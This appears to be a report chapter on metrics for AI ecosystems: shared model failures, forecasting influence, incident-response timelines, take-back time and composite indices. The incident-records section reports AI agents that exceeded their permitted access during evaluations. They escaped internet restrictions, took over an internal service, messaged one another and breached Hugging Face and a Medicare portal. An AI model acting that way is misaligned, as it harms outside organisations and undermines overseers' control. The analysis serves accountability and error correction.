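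Toups and colleagues then applied the approach to commercial services, using an audit that had sent 11 standard datasets to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022. The audit covered three tasks (recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text), with three competing services for each. In every dataset, all three services failed on the same case more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, about five times the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent.

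On another set of spoken digits, the services were much more accurate and all failed together on only 0.2% of recordings, but the ratio was about 200. The ratio can rise much higher when individual failures are rare, so ranking ecosystems by ratio alone would make the second case look far worse than the first. The rate is also needed to measure how many people have no working alternative, because the ratio only measures how far shared failures exceed what coincidence would produce.

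When Amazon improved its sentiment analysis service, it corrected 78 cases that both rivals also got wrong, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that both rivals got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that the rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected but only 10% of the errors it did correct.

Difficult cases probably explain part of the overlap, but difficulty alone would explain the results only if roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times harder than average. All three services also failed on some facial images even though human labellers had agreed on the emotion shown.

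Human judgement isn't necessarily more diverse than that of AI models. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results overlapped more than those of two AI models. But only the models showed a clear difference by skin tone. They both failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often for the darkest skin than they would have if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest skin.

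These studies of commercial services and medical images used test data, not real customers. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team didn't know where companies had deployed the services or who was using them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* later filled part of that gap with data on actual applicants. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% expected if decisions were independent at the average rejection rate. The study didn't measure how suitable the applicants were, so it can't show how many rejections were mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) does have correct answers, and all seven AI systems it tested failed the same 11 of 32 medical cases. But it deliberately uses unusual cases, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often the systems would fail with ordinary patients.

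### From AI forecasts to human ones

Shared AI errors would do more damage if people absorbed them, because human judgement would stop being an independent check. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events.

Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the effective-number formula the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates how alike they are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happen, even independent random forecasts centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86. But all three models also overestimated how likely events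 were, a shared bias that the definition of error can't explain.

To test whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for that, the crowd moved only an extra 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between them, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

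The result is weak evidence that no transmission occurred. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second forecast was the first recorded after 1 February 2023, which could be just two months after ChatGPT's launch. The three models that Spiro used to define the expected influence came out later, so forecasters couldn't have consulted them in time. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they had little reason to copy even the best model, whose average squared error was 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the crowd. Because the site reports a median, a minority could also copy an AI system without changing the reported forecast.

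Spiro also compared which topics people and models were too confident about. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. The similarity disappeared afterwards, but with only five topics, that change could easily be due to chance. If the models inherited these biases, asking one for a second opinion may confirm a mistake even when nobody has copied anything.

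### Calm records and deliberate outages

Joint failures are rare enough that an unsafe ecosystem can look safe for years. If all three AI systems in the beta-factor example go down together on one day in a thousand, there is a one-in-three chance of seeing no joint outage in three years. An evaluator who saw none could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one a year. The evaluator couldn't tell whether a shared cause takes all three systems down every few years or the systems fail fully independently, in which case a joint failure would occur about once in 2,700 years. The systems will probably also have changed by the time enough data exist.

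A *stress test* can be run before anything fails. Bank regulators, for example, specify a severe recession and have banks calculate whether their capital would last. A health ministry could similarly ask hospitals what would happen if their main AI provider were unavailable for three days. But a stress test covers only the shocks its designers imagine, and presumably few organisations before July 2024 had planned for their security software to crash their computers. It also misses dependencies that organisations don't know they have. A hospital that doesn't know its chatbot depends on Cloudflare will report no exposure to Cloudflare. A *reverse stress test* partly addresses these problems by starting from a breakdown, such as three lenders being unable to make decisions, and looking for possible causes. The kind of dependency data that financial regulators collect would make the search easier.

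Exercises that switch off a provider replace some of these estimates with observations. A lender could block its AI provider in one department for a few hours at random times, without warning staff, so that they can't prepare. It would record how much work stopped, how long staff took to find a substitute and how good their decisions were in the meantime. The exercise would give a recovery curve and a substitution time, expose unlisted dependencies, and show whether staff can still do the work themselves, which matters for human influence.

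Such exercises produce evidence much faster than waiting for real outages. A lender that copes with 24 in a row can be 95% confident that it would fail to cope in no more than about 12% of similar cases. But one lender's exercise barely affects the load on other providers, so testing whether they could absorb everyone's customers would require many lenders to switch at once. Hospitals would have to start with work where a delay harms nobody. Blocking a provider also doesn't simulate one that keeps running but gives everyone the same wrong answer. Planted errors are a better test of that. Because the organiser decides when the provider fails, the exercises can't show how often real providers fail together, so estimates of β would still depend on incident logs and engineers' judgement.

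## Incident records as evidence of collective error correction

Incident logs often contain dates, so we can use them not only to count failures but also to work out how long people took to notice an error, tell those affected and correct it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the timelines for OpenAI's cases are detailed enough to try measuring these delays.

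*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* gives the main reason for such measurements. It argues that the gravest AI failure may be a decline in society's ability to detect, contest and correct errors, rather than any single bad output. People come to trust a system that is usually right more than they should, and serious failures are too rare to remind them to keep checking it, so they miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

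The paper therefore recommends that every safety review assess whether an AI system improves or degrades the institution's capacity to correct errors, before anyone counts faster work as progress. Reviewers would check whether people can trace, contest and audit decisions, draw on varied sources, and learn from near misses, and whether experts can override the system. But the paper is a perspective piece with no data on whether this capacity is declining, and it describes its indicators as illustrative, not validated.

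### Six stages

Correcting an error fully involves six stages, each of which needs its own metric:

- *Detection*: someone notices the error. The metrics are the median number of days from event to detection and the share of errors that outsiders found first.
- *Attribution*: someone establishes which system caused it and who runs that system. The metric is the median number of days from detection to a confirmed cause.
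- *Disclosure*: those responsible tell the people affected. The metric is the median number of days from detection until the news reaches someone who can act on it.
- *Stopping*: the harmful activity or the exposure ends. The metric is the median number of days from detection to that point.
- *Repair*: people undo the damage. The metrics are the share of the damage they undo and, for decisions that someone contested, the share they reverse.
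- *Prevention*: a change makes the error less likely to recur. The metric is how often, and how soon, the same kind of error comes back.

A median alone can hide the worst case. If a company finds five errors after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 300 days, the median delay is 3 days, so the company should also report the longest delay.

The share of errors found by outsiders is hard to interpret. A high share could mean that a developer's monitoring is poor, but a share of zero could mean that nobody outside can look. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, a list of incidents involving that government, academics reportedly spotted invented references in a A$439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte had prepared with some help from generative AI. The academics could do this because they had access to the report, whereas outsiders can't read the logs of an AI company's internal tests.

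The share of contested decisions reversed has a similar problem. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 1,000 applications, 50 people appeal, and staff reverse 20 of the refusals. That 40% reversal rate might reflect a fair appeals process or a bad system. To find out, the lender could re-examine 190 of the 950 refusals that nobody contested. If 19 of those were wrong, then probably about 95 of the 950 were, and the lender has corrected at most about 17% of its wrong refusals (20 of at least 115). This is a much better measure of error correction than the 40%, but the lender can't get it from its appeals records.

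### Eighty-eight days at Medicare

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, and Prime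 Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

So 83 days passed between the event and the email. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the US date of the event, 18 June. Counting from there to the Australian date of the email would give 84 days.) The portal went offline on day 88. Detection took up to 54 of those 88 days, disclosure another 29, and the agency's response 5. A regulator who knew only the total might try to make Services Australia respond faster, even though almost all of the delay came before the agency had heard about the event.

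ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. The government also had delays. Ministers' staff worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The date of a public announcement is therefore a poor proxy for when those affected found out.

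### Hugging Face and the alerts that came before

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and also went to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

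| Days after the event began | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 at most | 5 at most |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 54 at most | 9 |
| Those affected learn the cause | 83 | 9 |
| Intrusion or exposure ends | 88 | 2 |
| First public disclosure | 97 | 5 |

Public accounts disagree on when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, so its detection time is only an upper bound. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company noticed the intrusion in the same week as its disclosure, which suggests 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on 11 July. Either way, detection was much faster than in the Medicare case, mainly because Hugging Face was watching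 its own systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had independently detected and stopped the activity on those systems.

OpenAI's figures look much worse if timing starts earlier. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents had disallowed internet access. An alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken over the service completely. OpenAI took it offline the same day, made repairs and had a rebuilt version running within hours. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

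The response of 5 July was excellent by most timing metrics, but it fixed the weaknesses that responders had found without changing the agents' behaviour. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet through it again, and three days after that they were inside Hugging Face. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't realised that the agents were exchanging messages, or that this mattered. Speed metrics don't show whether responders corrected the right problem, so the prevention stage needs a measure of recurrence.

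Incident records should also give two dates for detection, one for the first signal and one for when somebody with the power to stop the activity understood it. The alert that led OpenAI to end the evaluations came on 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is right, an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the activity, since the staff on call received the June alert and let the run continue. OpenAI's planned changes address this more directly. They include fixed triggers for escalation based on severity, clear rules on who can halt an evaluation, and tools that end one automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

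It is too early to say how well these changes work. In late September, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* linked to a report that OpenAI had paused training and tool use for its top models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions. That looks like a recurrence about two months after OpenAI tightened its controls, though the pause also means that this time somebody noticed and stopped the work.

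OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the earlier alerts or the response from 19 July onwards, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of those stages.

The case also shows how having a variety of models can help with error correction. Hugging Face used AI models to work through more than 17,000 logged events, but commercial models blocked some of its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM 5.2, an openly published model that it could run on its own computers. If every available model had refused the same requests, the investigation would presumably have taken much longer.

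A first account can be both prompt and wrong in places. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face expanded its initial notice on 27 July, later corrected the stated duration of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its account of third parties' role. Dubach thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty for its date. A metric that penalised every later revision would push companies towards checking for as long as OpenAI did, which was 29 days.

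Much less is known about Anthropic's cases. On 30 July, the company disclosed breaches by its models that dated back to April, so the earliest took between 91 and 120 days to become public. These dates aren't enough to work out how long each stage took, because the total would be the same whether Anthropic detected that breach and told the victim in April or found it only in July.

### Whether people could take the work back

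If correcting an AI system's errors one at a time isn't enough, people may want to stop using it. *Reversibility* is whether people can still undo a decision or take back what they have delegated to AI, and how difficult or expensive that would be.

For single decisions, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* suggests counting the irreversible actions that follow from each model error. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, for example, but it couldn't undo the copying of private code. An error rate that treats these harms alike would miss the difference that matters most to the victim.

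One could measure a delegated task's *take-back time*, which is how long people would need before they could do the work themselves to an acceptable standard. It differs from substitution time during an outage because switching to another AI provider doesn't count.

Suppose a tax office had 40 caseworkers who each handled 25 cases a week, or 1,000 in total. It then automated the work, and only 10 people who know how to do it remain. If the office had to take the work back, those 10 could immediately handle a quarter of the cases. If it could train 10 more every three months, it would take nine months to recover fully and would build up a backlog of 19,500 cases. If it had kept 30 caseworkers, it would recover in three months with a backlog of 3,250 cases, a sixth as many.

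A contract that lets the office cancel the AI service at any time would be evidence that the office is allowed to stop using it, but not that staff could do the work without it. A better test is to have staff handle a random sample of cases by hand every month and record their speed and accuracy. This also keeps them in practice and gives the office an independent check on the AI system's decisions.

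A developer trying to shut down a system can miss versions that are still running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. If a developer doesn't have a full list of what is running, the announced shutdown date is only the earliest the system could have stopped.

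### A biased sample

These metrics all describe incidents that somebody found, recorded and disclosed. Such incidents are unlikely to be typical, because errors that interrupt a service or affect a large organisation are easier to find than a wrong answer that one person believes. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. It finds that systematic data on frequency and severity are limited even for well-documented harms such as AI-assisted fraud.

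Press attention also biases incident records, because the number of reports measures newsworthiness better than harm. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the Medicare case, which was in the headlines for weeks because it involved a foreign company's agent and a trusted national institution. Yet Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling it "relatively minor".

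A rise in recorded incidents can mean more harm or better detection. The 2026 cases show how much the count depends on who is looking. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old logs and found the Medicare incident, which had happened three weeks before the attack. It disclosed six more incidents in September, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions that the company later notified Australia about a sixth government site. A chart by date of disclosure would show a surge in the autumn, although at least some of the events happened in June. Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids this mistake, but the most recent months will always look too good because some of their incidents haven't been found yet.

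A more thorough search can make the timing metrics look worse. Suppose a company has ten incidents, catches four within two days and doesn't notice the rest. Its median time to detection is at most two days. If a later review finds the other six after 200 days, the median jumps to 200 days, although the company now knows much more than it did. OpenAI has said it will review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any incident from that month that it found in October 2026 would have a detection time of at least ten months, so its record would look worse than that of a company that never looked.

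Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to find such interactions if they existed, which the absence of findings doesn't show.

*Capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many incidents everyone missed. If a developer finds 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 5 are on both lists, then the developer has found half of the outsiders' incidents and probably about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of 40, of which 15 are on neither list. The method requires the two searches to be independent. If both rely on similar AI models that miss the same subtle cases, their errors will be correlated, so the lists will overlap too much and the estimate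 will be too low.

### Near misses and planted errors

Aviation and medicine have dealt with this problem for longer. Both collect reports of *near misses*, errors that could have done harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide more data and an earlier warning. Pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially to NASA instead of their regulator, and NASA has no power to punish them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends similar channels for AI, with protection for people who raise concerns, and proposes the rate of near-miss reports as an indicator.

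The Medicare case included a near miss, when the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before it got into the portal. In September, Marles described the agent's contacts with that institute and two other bodies as apparently "entirely normal". A count of successful breaches would omit the failed attempt, but an alert about it could have prompted someone to stop the agent before it reached Medicare. Alerts such as OpenAI's on 27 June are useful in the same way, provided someone reviews the ones staff dismissed.

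But the number of near-miss reports is as ambiguous as the number of incidents. A hospital with many reports may be dangerous, or its staff may be willing to speak up. Planted errors help because the organiser knows how many there are. Airports use software to project images of weapons onto the X-ray screens that security staff are watching, and medical laboratories test samples whose contents the sender already knows. For AI, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch, and introducing controlled faults into real workflows to see whether an organisation detects, contains and recovers from them.

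An organisation can use the detection rate to interpret its error count. Suppose it records 50 AI errors one year and 90 the next, while the share of planted errors that its staff catch rises from 25% to 60%. The estimated number of real errors falls from 200 to 150, even though recorded errors rose by 80%. But these estimates are rough. If the 60% comes from catching 12 out of 20 planted errors, the second year's total could be anywhere from about 110 to 250, so the organisation would need many more tests to be confident of an improvement.

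Planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Like stress tests, they cover only problems that someone has already thought of, and before 2026 few would have included agents leaving messages for one another. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI reviewer might also look harder at a case it recognises as a test.

Institutions can test the later stages too. Services Australia could have sent a harmless test notice to its own public mailbox and timed how long it took to reach someone with the authority to take a portal offline. In September, a real notice took about five days, including a weekend.

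## Composite indices and the problem of weights

A regulator with reliable figures for all four criteria may still not know whether an AI ecosystem is improving, because some figures can rise while others fall. A *composite index* combines several indicators into one score. The best known is probably the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates for each country from data on health, education and income.

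### How to build an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides the process of building an index into ten steps. The four that matter most here are defining the concept, choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, and weighting and combining them.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through an example for Benin. The scale for life expectancy runs from 20 years to 85, so Benin's 60.8 years become (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.63. Benin scores 0.40 for education and 0.55 for income. UNDP gives the three dimensions equal weight and takes their *geometric mean* (the cube root of their product), which gives 0.515.

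The endpoints of each scale can matter as much as the weights. The tax office that would need nine months to take its casework back from an AI system scores 0.25 if the scale treats one year as the worst possible result, but 0.85 if it treats five years as the worst.

Weights are also hard to justify. The OECD's handbook covers eight ways to choose them, including statistical techniques and public opinion. The OECD had expert groups advise on the weights for some of its indices. But no method can determine how much human influence is worth compared with diversity, because that is a value judgement.

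The final score also needs a threshold. UNDP calls human development "low" when a country's index score is below 0.550, a cut-off it derived from how countries compared with one another between 2004 and 2013. There is only one global AI ecosystem, so this kind of threshold can be set only for its parts, such as countries or companies.

### A country without a pass mark

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. They divide this into three parts. *Vulnerability* means background conditions that make a society easier to harm. *Coping capacity* is what it can use to respond and recover straight after a shock. *Adaptive capacity* covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the longer term. Their prototype has indicators for two kinds of AI-assisted attack,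 including these:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use, share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality |
| Coping capacity | Number of security specialists, how widely people install security updates | Medical stockpiles, training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Good security practice, supply of future specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

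The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some results were fairly clear. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. Among its businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% had experienced a cyberattack, compared with 19.5% across the OECD. Other results conflicted. An international cybersecurity index placed Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, so an average of the two results would describe neither accurately.

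Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score, and they couldn't say whether Australia's resilience was adequate because they hadn't defined an ideal level or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, but a country can rank fifth in the world and still be unprepared, or move up because others got worse.

The trial also shows how weights can enter an index without anyone choosing them. Australia's 100% score for risk communication appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a simple average would count it twice. Some of the proxies are also weak. The researchers used Australia's 1.8 million open-source developers on GitHub to stand in for cybersecurity specialists. One entry on chemical and biological defence policy includes a B-minus grade that apparently came from Claude.

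The useful findings were about particular gaps, such as medical stockpiles and the lack of screening for DNA orders. A government could act on those without an overall score. These findings cover only part of the resilience criterion. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding a category for loss of control over AI but found the definitions too undeveloped.

### What a company says it does

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. Instead of measuring how resilient a society is, they assess whether a company's decisions make it more so. They use 16 indicators, which they derived mostly from recommendations by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley:

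- Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely the company deploys agents and how much the agents may do without approval.
- Four concern coping capacity, such as whether someone can stop an agent quickly and whether logs record what it did.
- Eight concern adaptive capacity, such as testing before release, public incident reports and AI tools that help others defend themselves.

In a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 excerpts. Coverage was strongest where resilience fits Microsoft's product strategy, such as identity controls for agents and security products. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or limit its flexibility, such as fixed red lines, emergency shutdowns, incident disclosure and remedies for people harmed. The researchers also found that Microsoft was raising society's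 exposure by promoting increasingly autonomous "digital workers".

The number of matches was a poor guide to what Microsoft had promised, and scoring by it would have given the company high marks on two of its weaker points. Risk thresholds had the most matches, with 25, but the documents don't rule out deploying a model that reaches the critical level. They say only that it would get further review and mitigations. Error remediation had 15 matches, but "remediation" mostly meant repairing security weaknesses, not helping people whom an agent had harmed.

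Reading the excerpts solves that problem but doesn't show what the company actually does. Simons and colleagues can't verify that Microsoft carries out the measures it describes, and they call missing measures "absent-from-evidence, rather than absent-in-fact". A company that tests its agents thoroughly but publishes little would do worse than one that writes well about tests it rarely runs. The researchers present the trial as an illustration, not a score. They suggest that future work test whether independent coders agree, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. The second test will be difficult because companies that look harder for incidents also find more of them.

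Combining the 16 indicators into one score would raise the weighting problem again. A company with full marks on the eight indicators of adaptive capacity and zero on the rest would score 50% if all indicators were weighted equally, but 33% if the three capacities were weighted equally.

### Power between groups

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index closer to the human influence criterion. The index is meant to track how power is spread among four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society, which includes the general public. In the paper's definition, one group has power over another if what the first wants affects what the second does.

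For each pair of groups, in each direction, the index would describe six things:

- the resources the first group can draw on
- the means by which it can use them
- which parts of the second group's behaviour it can affect
- how much it can change the probability of each response
- what exerting this power costs the first group
- what complying costs the second

Four groups form 12 such relationships, so there would be at least 72 entries. A government's power over AI companies, for example, would include its ability to pass laws and how much it costs companies to obey them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues warn against reducing a group's power to one number, because a company may have great power over universities but little over a government. They plan to publish a profile of each group, scores for each relationship and a written explanation.

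No scores or weights exist yet. The researchers recommend choosing the details by the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until the results settle. Anonymity matters because an academic or a campaigner might otherwise defer to someone from a large company. The aim is to give early warning when the balance of power shifts, not to make power equal, since governments should arguably have more say over regulation than companies do.

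Even a finished version would miss some losses of influence. It compares groups, so it wouldn't show one part of the public gaining while another loses. It also defines power as a relation between human actors, so if a ministry let an AI system decide all its cases, its power over citizens could look unchanged even though no official was making the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux's decisive coalitions would show that change, provided someone recorded the AI system as a decision-maker.

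### One bad score among four

Suppose an evaluator gives an ecosystem 0.9 each for error correction, diversity and resilience, but only 0.1 for human influence. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52, and the minimum is 0.1. A second ecosystem that scores 0.7 on everything would have the same arithmetic mean but a much higher geometric mean and minimum.

Changing the weights can also change which ecosystem ranks higher. If human influence has a weight of 10% in the arithmetic mean and the other criteria have 30% each, the first ecosystem scores 0.82 and ranks higher. If human influence has a weight of 40% and the others have 20% each, the first ecosystem scores 0.58 and ranks lower.

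The combining rule also determines which improvements look worthwhile:

| Rule | Original scores | Human influence rises to 0.2 | Diversity rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With an arithmetic mean, a government could ignore human influence and still raise the index by improving what already works. A geometric mean makes this less attractive but still lets a gain in one component offset a loss in another. For example, human influence could fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without lowering the index if diversity rose from 0.45 to 0.9.

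UNDP faced the same choice in 2010, when it switched the HDI from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the change was meant to stop the index from treating its dimensions as perfect substitutes. Critics complained that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defender of the change replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the results. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) countered that, on the same data, the new formula substantially lowered the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Choosing the rule before calculating any scores would avoid some of this dispute.

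The choice should depend on how the parts work together. UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean *within* education because it thinks progress in children's schooling can reasonably make up for low schooling among adults. In collective error correction, each stage depends on the one before, so the rates should be multiplied. If people detect 90% of errors but can stop only 10% of those they detect, they stop 9% of all errors. The arithmetic mean of the two rates is 50%, which greatly overstates the share of errors stopped.

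When criteria can't make up for one another, the best rule is to set a minimum for each and pass an ecosystem only if it meets them all. *Optimising for Flourishing* proposes a similar rule for individual AI projects. A project needs a positive overall result that holds up under different weights, no important dimension of well-being may fall below an agreed level, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss.

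If someone insists on a single number, the minimum comes closest to this rule. But the minimum is sensitive to measurement error. If all four true scores are 0.6 and each measurement is typically off by 0.1, the lowest of the four will average about 0.5. Adding more criteria would push it lower.

The four criteria may not all need an equally strict floor. Very fast error correction might make up for some lack of diversity, if a provider could correct a shared mistake before it harmed many people. The case for a strict floor is strongest for human influence, because people need it to repair the other three.

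No rule for combining indicators can recover information that the indicators leave out. UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI that deducts for inequality within each dimension, which lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. UNDP notes that this version doesn't capture overlapping inequalities, such as when the same people have poor health, little schooling and low incomes. Capturing them would require data on all three for each person. An AI index built from separate averages couldn't show whether the same people lose out every time, which is also the weakness of the lenders' separate tests.

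### When one criterion improves at another's expense

A dominant provider can spread an error, or a correction, to everyone at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems, and each provider releases one faulty update a year that stops its system for a day. With one provider, all 100 hospitals lose their system on the same day. With ten providers serving ten hospitals each, every hospital still loses one day a year, but usually no more than ten are affected at a time, and the others can take urgent patients. If the single provider can repair its system in half a day, the average loss halves, but all 100 hospitals still lose the system at the same time.

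Central control doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, but that didn't repair the machines the update had already crashed. Gandhi and colleagues report losses of more than A$1 billion in Australia alone. Simons and colleagues favour decentralised governance for AI agents, partly because people close to a local failure know more about it and can respond sooner. They also cite a warning that decentralised markets tend to overproduce socially harmful goods.

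Requiring human sign-off can also conflict with error correction. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day about misbehaving agents, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each shutdown. Five reviewers working eight hours can handle 240 alerts, so 760 agents keep running. An index that counted every sign-off as human influence would give this arrangement a higher score. Companies are already moving away from such arrangements. The Microsoft documents describe AI agents that investigate 75% of incoming security incidents on their own.

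Removing people also has a drawback. Simons and colleagues point out that people in a group bring different knowledge and experience, and the resulting friction helps them notice problems and change course. One compromise is to let software pause an agent immediately but require a person's approval to restart it. That works for an agent that drafts reports, but not for one whose sudden stop would endanger a patient.

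Even within resilience, Gandhi and colleagues describe a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may require changing it. A hospital that returns to its failed provider within a day has a better recovery time than one that spends a week setting up a second provider, but the slower hospital may be much safer the next time a provider fails.

An index can hide these trade-offs completely. If moving every hospital to one provider raises error correction from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers diversity from 0.8 to 0.5, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all stay the same. An evaluator who publishes an index should therefore publish the separate scores beside it.

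### Judging by outcomes instead

One could avoid weighing the four criteria by asking whether people's lives go well, and treating influence, diversity and the rest only as means to that end. *Optimising for Flourishing* proposes six dimensions of success: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Its main metric, Return on Flourishing, is the change in these dimensions divided by the resources spent.

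The paper illustrates the metric with an invented company that introduces AI. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the paper's rules, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining and keeping important decisions with people. This is a strength of the approach, since none of the four criteria would necessarily detect a loss of meaning.

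Outcome measures also have the problem of weights. The paper's overall flourishing score is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, which is why it needs floors as well. It is also harder to attribute outcomes to AI across a whole ecosystem than within one company. The invented company introduces AI in some units before others and compares them, but when nearly everyone adopts AI at once, there is no similar group without AI to compare against.

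The more basic reply is that people can fare well even after losing influence. Suppose two countries report the same high well-being, but only the first could replace the AI systems that run its public services. The second couldn't, though the systems happen to serve its people well. A well-being survey would show no difference until the systems, or whoever controls them, stopped serving people's interests, and by then the second country would have no way to correct them. Human influence isn't one of the six dimensions, although the possible indicators include autonomy at work and civic participation.

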